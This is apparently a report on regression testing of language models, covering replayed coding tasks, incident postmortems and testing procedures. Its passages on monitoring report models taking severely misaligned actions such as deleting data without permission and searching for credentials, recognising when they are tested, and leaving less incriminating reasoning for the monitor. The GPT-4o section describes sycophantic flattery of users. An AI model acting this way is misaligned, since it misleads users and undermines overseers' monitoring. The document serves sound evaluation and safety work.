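A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. The results depend on the state of the systems it calls at the time, which is hard to reconstruct later. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead is unsafe, because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had four aids: the original run, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. It could also execute some commands in a copy of the code. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated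 run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the runs apart.

This is good evidence that the runs look realistic, but it doesn't show that the responses in them are correct. The original run helps least on tasks where the candidate takes a different path from the old model, and a regression is most likely on those tasks. The study also covered only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code.

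In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports one comparison between a replay's prediction and the model's real use inside the company. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI monitored the internal use and found an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. Even if no task produced a flag for both models, the paired test from the theory section gives z = 3.8, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. Astra would therefore pass a release test on the total number of flags but could fail a separate test for credential searches.

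Some of the fall could also come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects, because the monitor reads each model's written reasoning and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. This matters less for visible actions such as deleting files. The severe flags are also too few to divide among slices, since a slice with 3% of the tasks would contain about two of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.

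### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. It is a particular problem for regression tests because the tendency changes between versions. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes signs of test awareness rising from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of a single training run. If the candidate model recognises more of the tests than the current model does, its score can improve without any change in how it treats users.

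Replayed conversations contain few of the usual clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested by asking a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test, and by searching GPT-5.2's reasoning for comments about being graded or monitored.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about graders or monitors |
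|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answer, since a mathematics problem has the same solution either way. The danger is greater in slices that test whether a model follows rules or admits failure. For those, replayed requests are a better choice than cases a team has written itself.

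Simulated tools may reintroduce clues that the model is being tested. In the coding replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so OpenAI could not tell how much of the difference was due to the simulation and how much to newer models mentioning tests more often. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

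### Privacy and outside checks

The June study automatically removed names, account details and other identifying information before anyone used the conversations, and published only totals. This protects users but makes slices harder to build. A team that strips account details first can no longer tell which requests came from business customers or from a given country. It would have to attach a broad label, such as the country, before removing the rest, and avoid slices so small that the label could identify someone.

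Outsiders can't repeat the study because they have neither the traffic nor the models' full written reasoning. Public conversations, such as those in WildChat, are a partial substitute for the traffic. Sheahan and Carroll found that removing the reasoning raised the average error of WildChat forecasts for misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled, however, for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

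The researchers also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97). But the researchers had no production data from the other companies to check the rates against, and the judge was an OpenAI model. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, though both judges could share a bias.

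## Incident reports: degradations that existing tests missed

When a software service fails badly, the company that runs it often publishes a postmortem, an account of what broke, why nobody caught it sooner and what the company will change. OpenAI and Anthropic have between them published three detailed postmortems about drops in the quality of their models' answers. These postmortems describe seven changes that made a product worse for users despite the company's release checks.

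### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Users soon posted examples. Fortune quoted the author Tim Urban, who reported feeling "like Mark Twain" after asking the model for feedback on a manuscript.

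By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had first tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals determine which answers a model learns to give more often, and users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

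OpenAI had also tested the combined model offline on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test, which compares reactions to the new and old versions, seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

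The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Because the test results were good, OpenAI released the model despite these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured approval through ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly to win approval. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Fortune, compared the episode to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that won taste tests in the 1980s and then failed with customers. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

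OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, would now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good.

### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time. The company runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use the models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

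| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API only; no share published |
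| Compiler bug in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API only; no share published |

The routing fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

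The wrong configuration sometimes gave a high probability to words or symbols that did not belong in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

A workaround hid the compiler bug from December 2024 until August 2025. To write text, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, keeps the most probable tokens and picks one of them at random. Anthropic's TPU software found the most probable tokens with a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. They added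 the workaround to deal with this. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug in the approximate method. It returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. None showed the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy tests.

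Users noticed the faults first. Some complained in early August, and by the end of the month developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not inspect many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

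Anthropic expanded its public account of the incident as it learned more. In its first notice, in August, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, it attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an update to the serving software. On 9 September, its status page *Model output quality* (2025) described two more faults that affected other models. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second of these. The August notice had therefore covered only one of the three faults and given the wrong start date for the incident.

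Anthropic reversed the faulty changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one. It added a release check for unexpected characters and developed tests that better distinguish working versions of its serving software from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system and to build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

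### Anthropic's Claude Code changes, March and April 2026

The next incident came from the harness, the software around a model that manages its instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Within the product, Anthropic explained the change and made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default and many complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

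On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make resuming old sessions cheaper. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic temporarily stores this text to save computation, but removes it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it also deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing the stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

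This bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

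On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

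Users again noticed the problem first. An AMD senior director wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic says the repairs were possible because people submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples. It now plans to run a broad test suite for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version.

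### Why separate faults looked like a general decline

In both Anthropic incidents, users described a model that had vaguely become worse, and the dates explain much of the confusion. In 2026 the faults overlapped like this:

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in the latest version of Claude Code | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort | Those who kept the default |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort and lost reasoning | Those who kept the default, and those who returned to a session after an hour |
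| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning | Those who returned to a session after an hour |
| 10 to 15 April | None | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A developer who had chosen high effort and finished every task in one sitting would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who kept the default and took long breaks would have had two problems at once, which ended on different days. The two could have disagreed in good faith about whether anything was wrong. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described users' anger on 14 April, when none of the three faults was active in the latest version.

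The 2025 faults were even harder to recognise. They produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and with the compiler bug the same prompt could succeed once and then fail. Because routing was sticky, two people using the same model in the same hour could have very different experiences.

Faults that affect few answers also barely change the number of complaints. Suppose users complain about one in 1,000 normal answers and one in 100 bad ones. If 0.8% of answers are bad, as might have been true of Sonnet 4 in early August, complaints rise by only 7%, which a busy week could easily cause. If 16% are bad, complaints rise to 2.4 times the normal number. This fits Anthropic's account, in which complaints at first looked like ordinary variation, then surged on 29 August. The company did not immediately connect the surge with that day's routing change.

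The faults depended on the server, the effort setting or the age of the session, so sorting the complaints by topic or customer type would not have helped much. If every complaint had included those details, Anthropic could have compared complaint rates between servers. In the example, from the first day, the rate for the wrong servers is ten times the normal rate.

### Four reasons the tests missed the faults

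None of the three reports discusses slice tests, so the answers in the last column of this table are inferences from the facts the companies published. Several faults had more than one cause, and the table gives the main one.

| Fault | Main reason the tests missed it | Could a slice test have caught it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No test for the behaviour | Probably, with a suitable grader |
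| Stray characters and broken code | No test for the behaviour | Probably, on the live TPU servers |
| Misrouted requests | No slice for the condition | Probably, with a slice for each type of server |
| Lost reasoning | No slice for the condition | Perhaps, if the test included an idle hour |
| Length limit | Too little sensitivity | Probably, with enough tasks |
| Compiler bug | Test environment unlike production | Doubtful; a unit test would suit it better |
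| Lower default effort | The tests did show a loss | Perhaps, with a slice of hard tasks |

The last row doesn't fit any of the four causes. Anthropic knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results and judged the shorter waits worth it. If the loss fell mainly on hard tasks, a separate slice for them would have shown a larger drop and might have changed the decision. The AMD director's complaint about complex engineering fits that explanation but could refer to something else. If the loss was spread evenly, slices would have added nothing, and Anthropic's mistake was to accept a larger drop than its users would.

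### No test for the behaviour

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy by collecting messages in which people ask for an opinion of their own work or describe a rash plan, and having a grader mark undeserved praise in the answers from both versions of the model. Users noticed the change within days, so a few hundred messages would probably have been enough. The grader could not have relied on users' ratings, since those helped cause the problem.

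*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person did. The baseline version may therefore already have had a milder form of the fault. A comparison with that version would have shown only the increase, so a fixed minimum score would have been a useful second check.

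A test for sycophancy would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on the result. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy but asks what the tests would have shown. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled its own testers because its other results were good, and it could have dismissed one bad score for the same reason. A rule that any failing slice blocks the release would have made the score harder to dismiss.

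OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus. A team that regularly samples production traffic is more likely to notice such a change and add a slice for it.

Stray characters are much easier to test for, because a program can search English answers for Thai or Chinese script without a grader. Anthropic has not said how often they appeared. If they appeared in one answer in 10,000, a check of 30,000 answers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The check would have had to run on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API, because Bedrock and Vertex AI did not have the fault.

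### No slice for the condition

Most slices select requests by content or sender. The routing fault depended on which server answered, so even a test set covering many languages and subjects could have missed it.

Suppose the long-input servers got 20 percentage points fewer answers right on short requests. With 0.8% of traffic affected, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. If the team sent the same short requests to both types of server, about 50 requests would usually reveal the drop, assuming that 30% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This would have been a small test, but it is easier to think of in hindsight, because a team that believes its routing works has little reason to test short requests on servers that should never receive them.

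The slice for the lost-reasoning bug would contain sessions that a user resumed after an hour's break. A test could start a programming task, move the clock forward, continue for several turns and compare the result with the same task done without a break. Anthropic calls such sessions a corner case, though an hour's break from a long programming task is not unusual. Replaying recorded sessions would have caught the bug only if the replay reproduced the pause.

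Even this test could have passed, because the unrelated experiment suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A conventional software check would have been more reliable. It could inspect the requests Claude Code sent after a pause and fail if earlier reasoning kept disappearing.

### Too little sensitivity

Anthropic tested the length limit, but its first set of tests showed no drop. A later set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has not published the number of tasks in either set. If the drop was three percentage points, and 10% to 20% of outcomes flip between versions, detecting it reliably takes roughly 700 to 1,400 tasks. A smaller suite could easily have missed it. The first set may also have missed the drop because it lacked a slice for the kind of task that got worse.

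The 3% drop could be partly due to chance, since it appeared in only one of the broader tests. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, though both were tested on the same tasks. Removing the limit was still sensible, because doing so was a small burden for Anthropic and any loss of coding quality would have harmed users more.

The tests were also insensitive to the 2025 faults because they scored only the finished program. An agent that writes a broken line of code, then notices and corrects it, passes such a test, but the user has waited longer and paid for more text. A slice test that also counted corrections or recorded the time taken would have been more likely to detect these faults.

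Outside monitors had similar trouble. In the forum discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff noted on 6 April 2026 that an independent tracker of Claude Code still showed "Nominal". Two of the three faults were active that day. The tracker ran 50 programming tasks a day, so a daily score near 50% would have had a standard error of about seven percentage points. Its tasks probably did not include an hour's break either. One forum comment is weak evidence, but with a standard error that large, a missed degradation is unsurprising.

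### A test environment unlike production

The compiler bug depended on batch size and on which operations ran before and after it, and turning on debugging tools could change its behavior. Anthropic's example of the bug gave correct results on a CPU. A slice test that sent requests one at a time to a quiet test server could therefore have passed every time. Running the suite on live servers under normal load would have had a better chance of catching the bug, though Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation.

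A unit test looks more promising. It would compare the approximate method with an exact one at every batch size in use and fail if the most probable token was missing. Anthropic had seen that symptom in December 2024, so a test written then might have failed as soon as engineers removed the workaround. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes a related criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who said that unit tests appeared to be missing. He noted that Anthropic's published example only printed its output, while the planned repairs relied mainly on more model evaluations.

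In 2026, employees' use of Claude Code was a poor substitute for a realistic test environment. Many of them used a version for testing new features, and an internal-only experiment helped hide the lost reasoning. A test through Anthropic's API would have missed all three Claude Code faults, because the faults were in the settings and text that Claude Code sent to the API.

### Faults that left the weights unchanged

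By the companies' own accounts, only one of the seven faults, the one from the GPT-4o update, involved new weights. Anthropic attributes all three faults of 2025 to infrastructure, though it doesn't explain why the long-input servers gave worse answers. The three faults of 2026 came from changes to a default setting, the handling of earlier reasoning and a prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the weights stayed the same.

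Companies have sometimes answered complaints that a model got worse by saying that its weights had not changed. When users said in 2024 that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison reproduced, that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, so the model could not have drifted. That may have been true at the time, but in 2025 the software was no longer the same everywhere, so unchanged weights did not guarantee the same answers.

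A team that runs its suite only when it retrains would not have run it for those six changes. The routing fault grew twentyfold after a change to load balancing, which few engineers would think of as a model update. Running the whole suite after every such change would be expensive, so it is more practical to run a small set of slice tests continuously through the live product.

### What incident reports leave out

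Companies choose which incidents to describe, and all three of these had already caused public complaints. A regression in a language with few speakers might never attract enough attention for a postmortem. This selection also explains why users noticed first in every case, so these cases don't show that users usually notice regressions before tests do.

The reports also give no count of the regressions that tests caught before release. OpenAI, for example, mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch but explains the failure of only one. Without that count, nobody can use the seven misses to calculate what share of regressions the tests fail to catch.

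The company at fault writes the report, and outsiders cannot inspect the test results or most of the affected conversations. The companies admit embarrassing mistakes, which makes their reports more believable, but they give few numbers. Apart from the 3% drop, they don't state how much the quality of the answers fell.

Outside evidence doesn't always match the official dates. According to LongPort, a financial news service, a user analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the median length of the model's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February 2026 to 720 by the end of the month, before the first change on Anthropic's list. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full". The analysis doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim, because Opus 4.6 arrived in February and a new model may reason more briefly without giving worse answers. But Anthropic's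 report starts in March and doesn't explain the earlier fall.

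## Interviews and documented practice: how teams build and maintain the tests

Postmortems describe unusual failures, so most evidence about how teams routinely test models comes from interviews with engineers and from procedures documented by companies, researchers and regulators.

### Two sets of interviews

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine-learning models in live use during the academic year 2021–2022. Two papers report on this one study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024).

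The researchers first recruited interviewees through the professional networks of the professors involved, which skewed toward large companies and the US West Coast. They then advertised in online communities to reach smaller companies. Of the 18 interviewees, six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at companies with 1,000 or more, and six at companies in between, but 12 were on the West Coast.

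Ten of the 18 engineers interviewed said they analysed the live model's failures and updated their validation data to prevent similar ones. The researchers asked open questions, so others may do the same without having mentioned it. But engineers who agree to discuss their working methods for an hour without pay may be more careful than most. The study shows that the practice was well established by 2022, but not what share of teams followed it.

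Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners before building Zeno. Ten of them kept test sets for particular kinds of input, under names such as "golden test sets" and "regression tests", and ran them with tools they had built themselves. The other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did.

Shankar and colleagues' study predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, and most products built on large language models. Their interviewees retrained their own models, at intervals from an hour to several months. A team that uses a supplier's language model usually can't retrain it, and the supplier may change it at any time. One of Cabrera and colleagues' interviewees had already had this problem with speech recognition. After an update, Google's service stopped detecting filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed to detect, so the team had to switch to Amazon's.

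### Slices defined in advance and slices added after failures

The engineers chose their slices in two ways. Before release, a manager in banking looked for groups on which the model did badly. The team sorted its data by the model's errors and built a validation set for each of these groups. Users defined most of the slices, and a tool suggested some.

An engineer at a small language-technology company waited for predictions to fail before expanding the test data. Every failed prediction went into one queue, which three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected more examples similar to each failure, and the team added them to the data it used to test later models.

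The weekly queue can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but only after they occur in live use and someone notices. The bank's method finds faults earlier, but it targets the current model's weaknesses, which poorly predict what the next update will break. A team with enough staff would do both and also keep slices on which the current model does well.

Where mistakes are dangerous, as in self-driving cars, companies gave this work to dedicated teams. These teams often created synthetic data resembling the live failures, which helps when a failure is too rare or too risky to wait for it to happen again. A separate team also makes it harder for developers to release a bad model in a hurry.

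Teams seldom released a model to everyone as soon as it passed the offline tests. Ten interviewees described releasing models to growing groups of users or servers, usually in one to four stages. Retraining was automatic, but engineers reviewed the results of each stage before approving the next.

### How Zeno stores slices and shows trends

Zeno lets a team save data slices and reuse them as tests. It scores each model version on the saved slices, marks failures in red and counts how many tests the newest version has failed.

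Zeno also fits a straight line through each slice's scores across versions and warns the user if the line slopes downwards significantly. This can catch a gradual decline that slice tests miss. Suppose a slice scores 90%, 88%, 87%, 85% and 83% in five successive versions. No score drops more than two points from the previous version, so every version passes a test with a two-point tolerance. But the line falls by 1.7 points per version, and the slope is clearly significant.

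The line is much worse at detecting a sudden drop. If a slice scores 90% on four versions and 80% on the fifth, the slope has a p-value of about 0.18, so the warning would not appear at the usual 5% level. A slice test would fail the fifth version at once. Zeno also marks slices whose scores vary a lot, which might catch the drop, but a team still needs slice tests as well as the trend line.

In four case studies, people used Zeno on models they were building or auditing, in one-hour sessions that included an interview. One confirmed that a classifier of phone screenshots did worse on rare types of screen. Another found that a model for detecting which way a person is speaking worked well up to three metres away but much worse at five. A researcher without technical training searched a collection of AI-generated images for prompts containing "scientist" and found that every matching image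 showed a man.

These are good results for less than an hour's work, but they concern finding weaknesses, not catching regressions. All four participants had early-stage models and used Zeno only briefly. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly study longer use, when saved slices and trends would matter most.

### Written procedures from 2026

Zhou, writing in January about language models in regulated software, proposes a small, frozen suite of important cases that covers the product's main uses and past failures. The tests would check for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaked private data, but would not require the model's wording to stay the same.

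The amount of testing would depend on the change. A switch to another supplier's model might require the whole suite and a new round of deliberate attacks, while a small edit to a prompt might need only part of the suite. This saves time, but someone has to judge correctly that an edit is small. At Anthropic, a single instruction about answer length lowered a test score by 3%. Running the whole suite automatically is safer where it costs little, and teams can keep the reduced version for tests that need human graders.

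Zhou also recommends deciding in advance which results block a release and who reviews them. Zhou sets no thresholds, though, and nobody has yet evaluated the proposal across several organisations.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, published in November, recommend testing every update on two sets, a persistent one and a fresh one that reflects changes in use. They add a measure of changed behaviour,

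D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)),

where g is the type of action that the system takes on request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving a payment. D is the share of requests for which the type of action changes. It requires no correct answers, so a team can calculate it for every slice at little cost. But it can't detect an answer that changes from right to wrong, because both count as answering. It also counts improvements, so a high D only tells the team which requests to inspect.

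For severe failures, Abbas and colleagues propose a maximum rate that must hold for each affected group as well as on average. This would protect small groups, but checking it takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 requests from a group, a team needs about 3,000 requests from that group with no failures. The paper is conceptual and does not test the method.

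*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is Alibaba's own account of the software it uses to serve about 100 language models. When engineers change a shared component, they choose tests based on which models, number formats, hardware arrangements and serving paths the change could affect. They run a broader set before each release.

The system also checks that the tests ran by looking for missing results, missing baselines and invalid measurements. When engineers change the test system itself, they compare the old and new lists of cases. These checks are useful because a slice test that silently stops running looks much like one that passes.

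A version that passes the tests serves a limited share of live traffic. Engineers compare its error rate, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the current version. If it does worse, they pause the rollout and can return to the old version.

These checks are suited to catching serving faults like Anthropic's in 2025, some of which depended on the hardware. Guo and colleagues report that some of their bugs appeared only under sustained traffic or on mixed hardware. But their slices are technical configurations, and the paper describes no tests by language or type of customer. Its main measure of reliability, the share of failed requests (below 0.01% on most later days), counts only requests that ended in an error, so a fluent wrong answer would count as a success.

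### What the FDA asks of medical devices

In the United States, some changes to an approved medical device require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer can avoid this for planned updates to an AI model by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their risks and benefits. The FDA gives advice on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued it in August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

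The December 2024 text recommends the following for testing an update:

- compare the updated device with both the original device and the last modified version;
- define the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance for each planned change;
- keep the test data separate from the data used in development, and explain how to prevent bias if the same test data will serve several times;
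- if an update fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, record the failure and do not release that change.

Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one prevents small permitted losses from adding up. As an exception to the last recommendation, the manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A damaged data file would presumably qualify.

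The guidance calls for data that represent the intended patients, for example by race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. The manufacturer should explain whether identifiable groups, including those defined by combinations of these attributes, are adequately represented. An appendix of example questions includes which high-risk subgroups need evaluation, including groups defined by how a scan or other measurement was made. Another question is how the manufacturer will prevent an improvement in one measure, such as the share of sick patients detected, from causing an unacceptable loss in another.

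These recommendations do not call for every subgroup to keep its earlier score. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria and explains how it will choose the sample size, so it could include many patients from a small group and still test only the average. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA accepts other approaches that meet the law. Still, the guidance is the most specific of these documents about what to compare and when to stop.

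### The life of a slice test

Suppose customers complain that a support assistant mishandles refund requests in Portuguese. The team writes a rule to find these requests in recent traffic and labels a few hundred matches, including ones the assistant handled well. If the team kept only the failures, the current model would score 0% and no later model could do worse. Even with a fair sample, a slice with many failures is at first mainly a list of things to fix. It becomes a useful regression test once a model does well on it, and that model's score becomes the baseline.

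Each test needs an owner and a written rationale. Five of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees said that staff turnover made data checks hard to sustain, because a new engineer could not interpret the limits a former colleague had set. A few sentences would prevent this if they explained who the slice protects, what prompted it, and why the tolerance is two points and not five. Zhou suggests separate roles for developers, independent testers and subject experts, so the owner should preferably be someone whose own release doesn't depend on the result.

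Every recorded score should include the versions of the rule, the examples, the labels and any grader. Without these, a team that sees a lower score a year later can't tell whether the model got worse or a colleague edited the rule.

When the right answers change, for example because of a new refund policy, the owner has the affected examples relabelled and rescores the current model before testing any candidate. One of the FDA's example questions is whether the method for determining the right answer differs from the one used for the original device. If it does, the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

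Sometimes the tolerance has to change too, for example because the feature has become more important or the team now has enough examples to detect smaller drops. The team should make this change between releases and record the reason. Otherwise, a developer could loosen the tolerance just to let a failing candidate pass.

A team can retire a slice when the product drops the feature, when almost no traffic matches the slice's rule, or when another slice covers the same requests. If the only problem is that the team has used the examples too often, it should replace them and keep the rule. A long run of passes is a poor reason to retire a test, because most regression tests should pass most of the time. The team should archive the retired examples and results. Medical-device manufacturers must keep their records for the expected life of the device or two years, whichever is longer.

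Slice tests can also help a team remove old fixes. An engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study fixed a model's failure to recognise the Egyptian president's name by adding a simple text-matching rule, because retraining would have meant relabelling the training data. Such fixes accumulate, and another engineer said that removing them was too risky, even after the model had improved. If a team kept a slice for each fix, it could switch the fix off, run the suite and see whether the model still needed it.

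### A refresh that keeps the trend comparable

A team can refresh a slice in parts. Suppose the Portuguese refund slice has 300 examples. The team adds 100 from recent traffic, scores both the current model and the candidate on all 400, and then retires the oldest 100.

| Examples | Number | Current model right | Candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 200 | 180 (90.0%) | 181 (90.5%) |
| Retired | 100 | 90 (90.0%) | 90 (90.0%) |
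| New | 100 | 80 (80.0%) | 82 (82.0%) |
| Old set (kept and retired) | 300 | 270 (90.0%) | 271 (90.3%) |
| New set (kept and new) | 300 | 260 (86.7%) | 263 (87.7%) |

On the new set, the candidate scores 87.7% and the current model 86.7%, so the candidate is one point better. If 15 answers flipped between the two models, the lower confidence bound for the change is about −1.1 points, and the candidate passes a two-point tolerance. Comparing its score with the current model's last recorded score of 90.0% would make it fail.

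The team continues the trend line by adding the one-point gain to the old score and plotting the candidate at 91.0%. It marks the refresh on the chart and records the actual score of 87.7%. Economists link price indexes in a similar way when the basket of goods changes.

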